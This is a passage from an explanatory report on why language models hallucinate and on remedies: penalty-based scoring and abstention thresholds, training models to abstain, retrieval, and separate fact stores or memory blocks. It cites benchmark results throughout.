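| Switching off attention heads | Perplexity about the same on the test used to choose them; recall of facts unknown | Unknown | 44 to 94% fewer passages recited |

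## Trials of abstention and of facts stored outside the weights

Researchers have tried getting a model to abstain when it is unsure, and storing rare facts separately for the model to search. Both methods aim to stop the model from guessing when it lacks a fact, while keeping the accuracy that memorization provides.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Abstaining always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

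"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses AI graders to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6. Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, so this grading can shape the models.

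### How a penalty sets a threshold

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, then:

expected score from answering = p − L(1 − p)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4. At 80% confidence, a model should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. At 70%, its expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. A blind guess at a birthday would lose 2.99 points on average.

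Offering partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when an error would do no harm and abstain when it would.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also states the threshold t in each question, with a right answer scored 1 − t and a wrong one −t. According to the paper, this rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

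### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, using four models that were at the frontier in February 2026. The remedy was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

Each cell below gives the score without the check and then with it.

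| Model | Accuracy, scoring unstated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring unstated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

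The check lowered every model's accuracy when the question didn't state the scoring, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. But when the question did state the scoring, the check helped every model, including on plain accuracy.

In the condition where accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.73, the instructions told the model always to guess, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The gain therefore came from choosing between answers and isn't evidence that abstaining makes a model more accurate. It does show that a developer can adapt the same basic check to the scoring stated in the question.

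When the scoring was unstated, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of questions right and 28% wrong without the check, compared with 61% right and 9% wrong with it. The check removed 19 points of wrong answers and 10 points of right ones. For each of the four models, between a fifth and a third of the answers the check withheld were right.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering. For example, a model that gets 60% right and 25% wrong scores 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 at a penalty of 3. The models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at these penalties.

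A related comparison tested how often a cautious model declines questions it could have answered correctly. With no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. When told to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5%, but the share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9. About one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

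### What a prompt can't show about training

Kalai and colleagues changed the prompts and added a check but did not retrain the models, so their results show how finished models respond to a stated penalty. They don't show whether training with penalties would teach a model to detect gaps in its knowledge, because a model could also raise its score by declining whole categories of question. Nor do they show how models behave in ordinary use, where, as the researchers note, people rarely state a threshold.

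Some models barely respond to penalties for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that frontier models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong, even with penalties of up to 100 points on school mathematics problems. With a 100-point penalty, a model that always answers and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question.

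But language models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer when abstaining is an explicit option. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with an option to abstain. It attributes their abstentions to confidence, after accounting for each question's difficulty.

### Training models to abstain

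An early method, R-Tuning, tests a model on a set of questions and then fine-tunes it to say "I don't know" to those it got wrong. More recent methods use reinforcement learning. The model tries each question several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above the average for that question. *TruthRL* (2025) uses the same scoring as the net score in *AA-Omniscience*: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right.

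Training of this kind can make a model abstain too often. On a hard question, the model's early attempts may all be wrong answers or abstentions, so abstaining always scores best. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap", in which the model stops trying to answer before it has found answers it could have given. Accuracy then stops rising and can fall.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, measured both the wrong answers that such training prevents and the right answers that are lost. They applied it to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of factual questions, with no access to documents. Of the questions that models trained with TruthRL declined, the original models had answered 84% wrongly and 16% correctly.

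An outside check chose which answers to withhold as well as TruthRL did. When the researchers sampled several answers from the original model and withheld those that disagreed in meaning, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it also made the answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and left abstention to a separate confidence estimator. At the same answer rate, this approach averaged an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is modest, but an operator can also adjust the estimator's threshold for each use.

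Adjusting a trained model is harder. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should make them answer only when their confidence exceeds 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. The share of questions the models answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. The effect may depend on the models and the details of training.

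Reports also differ on how training a model to abstain affects its handling of answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that declined more unanswerable questions after training, with essentially unchanged accuracy on answerable ones. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested the same model and two others trained to abstain, giving each a few retrieved passages. All three declined more unanswerable questions but also attempted fewer answerable ones. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

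*AbstentionBench* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers makes models worse at abstaining, and that model size has almost no effect on how well they abstain.

The choice of questions to label also matters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose training data replace some answers with a marker meaning "I don't know". The developers use the marker for questions whose answers depend on a particular source or an unstated date, such as how many calories a product has. Questions about clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. Unlike R-Tuning's labels, these are based on the wording of the question rather than on what the model knows. Under such a rule, a question about a private citizen's birthday could keep its answer even if the model had never learned it, and Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unknown facts increases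 wrong answers.

### Why rare facts bear most of the cost

A model usually learns a fact less strongly when it appeared only a few times in training, so a confidence threshold removes rare facts first. Suppose a model gives the right birthday with 60% confidence for each of 1,000 people. At a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, answering every question would score 600 − 3 × 400 = −600, so the model should decline them all. It then avoids 400 false answers but also withholds 600 correct ones, losing some of the accuracy it gained by memorizing the birthdays.

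Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account. PopQA has many questions about obscure people, places and works, while TriviaQA covers better-known facts. The table shows the models trained with TruthRL's standard reward.

| Model | PopQA questions answered | Wrong among those | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.1% | 31.5% | 78.1% | 15.4% |
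| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4% | 27.9% | 90.1% | 10.8% |

The models declined most of the PopQA questions and still got about 30% of their remaining answers wrong. Much of this reflects missing knowledge, but the figures for the outside check show that the models lose right answers too. With no extra training, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 74% of TriviaQA with about 23% of its answers wrong. To approach that error rate on PopQA, it had to cut its answers from 37% of the questions to 15%. Wrong answers then fell from 19.5% of all questions to 3.7%, but right answers also fell by about a third, from 17.2% to 11.4%.

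Another training method produces the same pattern. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards a model equally for a right answer and for expressing uncertainty. Qwen3-8B trained this way declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions, but only 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Guo and Li showed that when storage is limited, some falsehoods get the same score as stored facts, so even a strict threshold can let them through.

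A model can withhold less by stating its confidence with each answer. At 60% confidence, "I think it was 3 July, but I'm not sure" describes what the model knows better than "I don't know" does. This works only if the model is well calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues report calibration errors above 70% for most models on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test. They also caution that some users ignore low-confidence warnings. A model that gave only wrong answers would still be perfectly calibrated if it assigned 0% confidence to each.

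### Searching for facts

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model does not need to recall the fact from its weights.

Retrieval greatly improves accuracy on rare facts. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a 360-million-parameter model four Wikipedia passages per question, which raised its accuracy on PopQA's rarest subjects from 22.7% to 36.9% and on a verified version of SimpleQA from 1.4% to 17.9%. (Yair Feldman, the first author, is not the Feldman who proved the memorization theorem.) In *DeclineCraft*, retrieval raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%.

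With ordinary retrieval, a model still learns facts in its weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) tries to prevent this during training. Software extracts facts as triples, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date, and puts them in a database. The training text still contains the dates, but the loss excludes them. Training therefore does little to make the model memorize a date, and the model learns to request it from the database instead.

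Co-LMLM replaces the triples with short pieces of text. The model produces a special marker where a fact belongs. The system then uses the model's internal state at that point as a search query and inserts the closest stored entry into the text. The paper compares this model with a standard one of the same size trained on the same web text.

| Model, 360 million parameters | PopQA, rare subjects | SimpleQA | Supported claims in generated biographies |
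|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.9% | 1.3% | 11.9% |
| Co-LMLM | 50.6% | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| Co-LMLM with lookups switched off | 17.3% | 0.5% | 16.2% |

The last row is evidence that most of the gain came from the external store. Fabricated specifics became less common, but two thirds of the claims in the biographies still lacked support. The models are very small, and the tests mainly cover the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, so they provide little evidence about rarer facts, such as a birthday in a local obituary.

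### Separate memory inside the model

Another approach keeps facts in parameters but loads only the parameters relevant to the question. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) grouped 3.2 billion web documents by topic, split each group into smaller ones, and gave the groups their own blocks of parameters. For each question, the system adds the best-matching blocks to a small main model. Because only documents on related topics update a block, other text is less likely to overwrite its rare facts.

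The researchers tested this on the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the elements that appeared least often in the training data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters improved from 17% to 83% while loading about 10% more parameters per question. Across seven tests that need specific knowledge, the plain model averaged 46.9%, compared with 49.2% with retrieved Wikipedia passages and 52.4% with memory blocks. For a smaller model, combining the two methods worked better than either alone. Even the rarest elements appear in many web documents, so the test doesn't show that such a memory would retain a fact that appears only once in the training data. They also didn't measure fabricated answers separately.

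Dedicated memory can make a model overconfident about rare associations. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models with a table that stores a learned entry for the last two or three tokens. When training repeated the same text, predictions on new text got worse with each pass, mostly after rare token combinations. The table let the model favour the one continuation it had seen, without correction from similar contexts. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict what followed a random 2% of three-token combinations, the gap between training and test loss grew by only 0.007 nats for those combinations, compared with about 1.0 for the others. A much larger training set greatly reduced the problem, but repeating rare facts to strengthen them could bring it back.

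### Correcting and deleting facts

A database entry is easier to change than a fact in the weights. An operator could edit the entry if the obituary misprinted a birthday, but OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the wrong date of birth in ChatGPT.

Yair Feldman and colleagues tested deletion with 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They removed the entries for 5% of this material and did no further training. On the deleted facts, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned them, and its other knowledge was intact. A standard unlearning method, which changes the weights, damaged related knowledge.

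Deletion works only for facts that went into the store. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the software that marked facts missed 19 of 723, and the model could still memorize those in its weights. The store also keeps a separate entry for each place where a fact appears, so an operator deleting a fact would have to find every copy. With ordinary retrieval, deleting a document doesn't remove what the model learned from it in training.

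Memory blocks allow only rough deletion. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. Blocking can remove access to a topic, but it can't single out one person's birthday, because a block has no readable entry for that fact.

Storing a personal fact outside the weights doesn't by itself keep it private. Anyone who can search the store may find someone's birthday more easily there than in the weights, but the store's operator can restrict access or delete the entry.

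### When the search finds nothing or the wrong thing

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search a wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and 300 of the questions concerned features documented only later. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The retrieved pages listed only other kinds of armour, so the model should have said it lacked the information.

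| Condition | Unanswerable questions on which models correctly abstained |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% |
| One search | 56.4% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% |

A failed search thus often helped models detect missing information, but after one search they still got more than four in ten of these questions wrong. Some wrong answers were invented numbers, and others were claims that the item didn't exist, which its absence from the wiki couldn't establish. These denials are a different kind of fabrication, and a score that counted every denial as an abstention would hide them.

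Further searching made models abstain less often and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than one point. One model correctly abstained on a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. A model searching for a private citizen could make the same mistake if it found the obituary of someone with the same name.

Co-LMLM has similar weaknesses. Most of its PopQA errors came from retrieving the wrong entry. If no entry is similar enough, the model generates text from its weights, which hold few facts by design. It rarely misused a fact it had retrieved, so it would probably copy a misprinted birthday too. Each entry points to its source document, though, so someone could trace the error and correct it.
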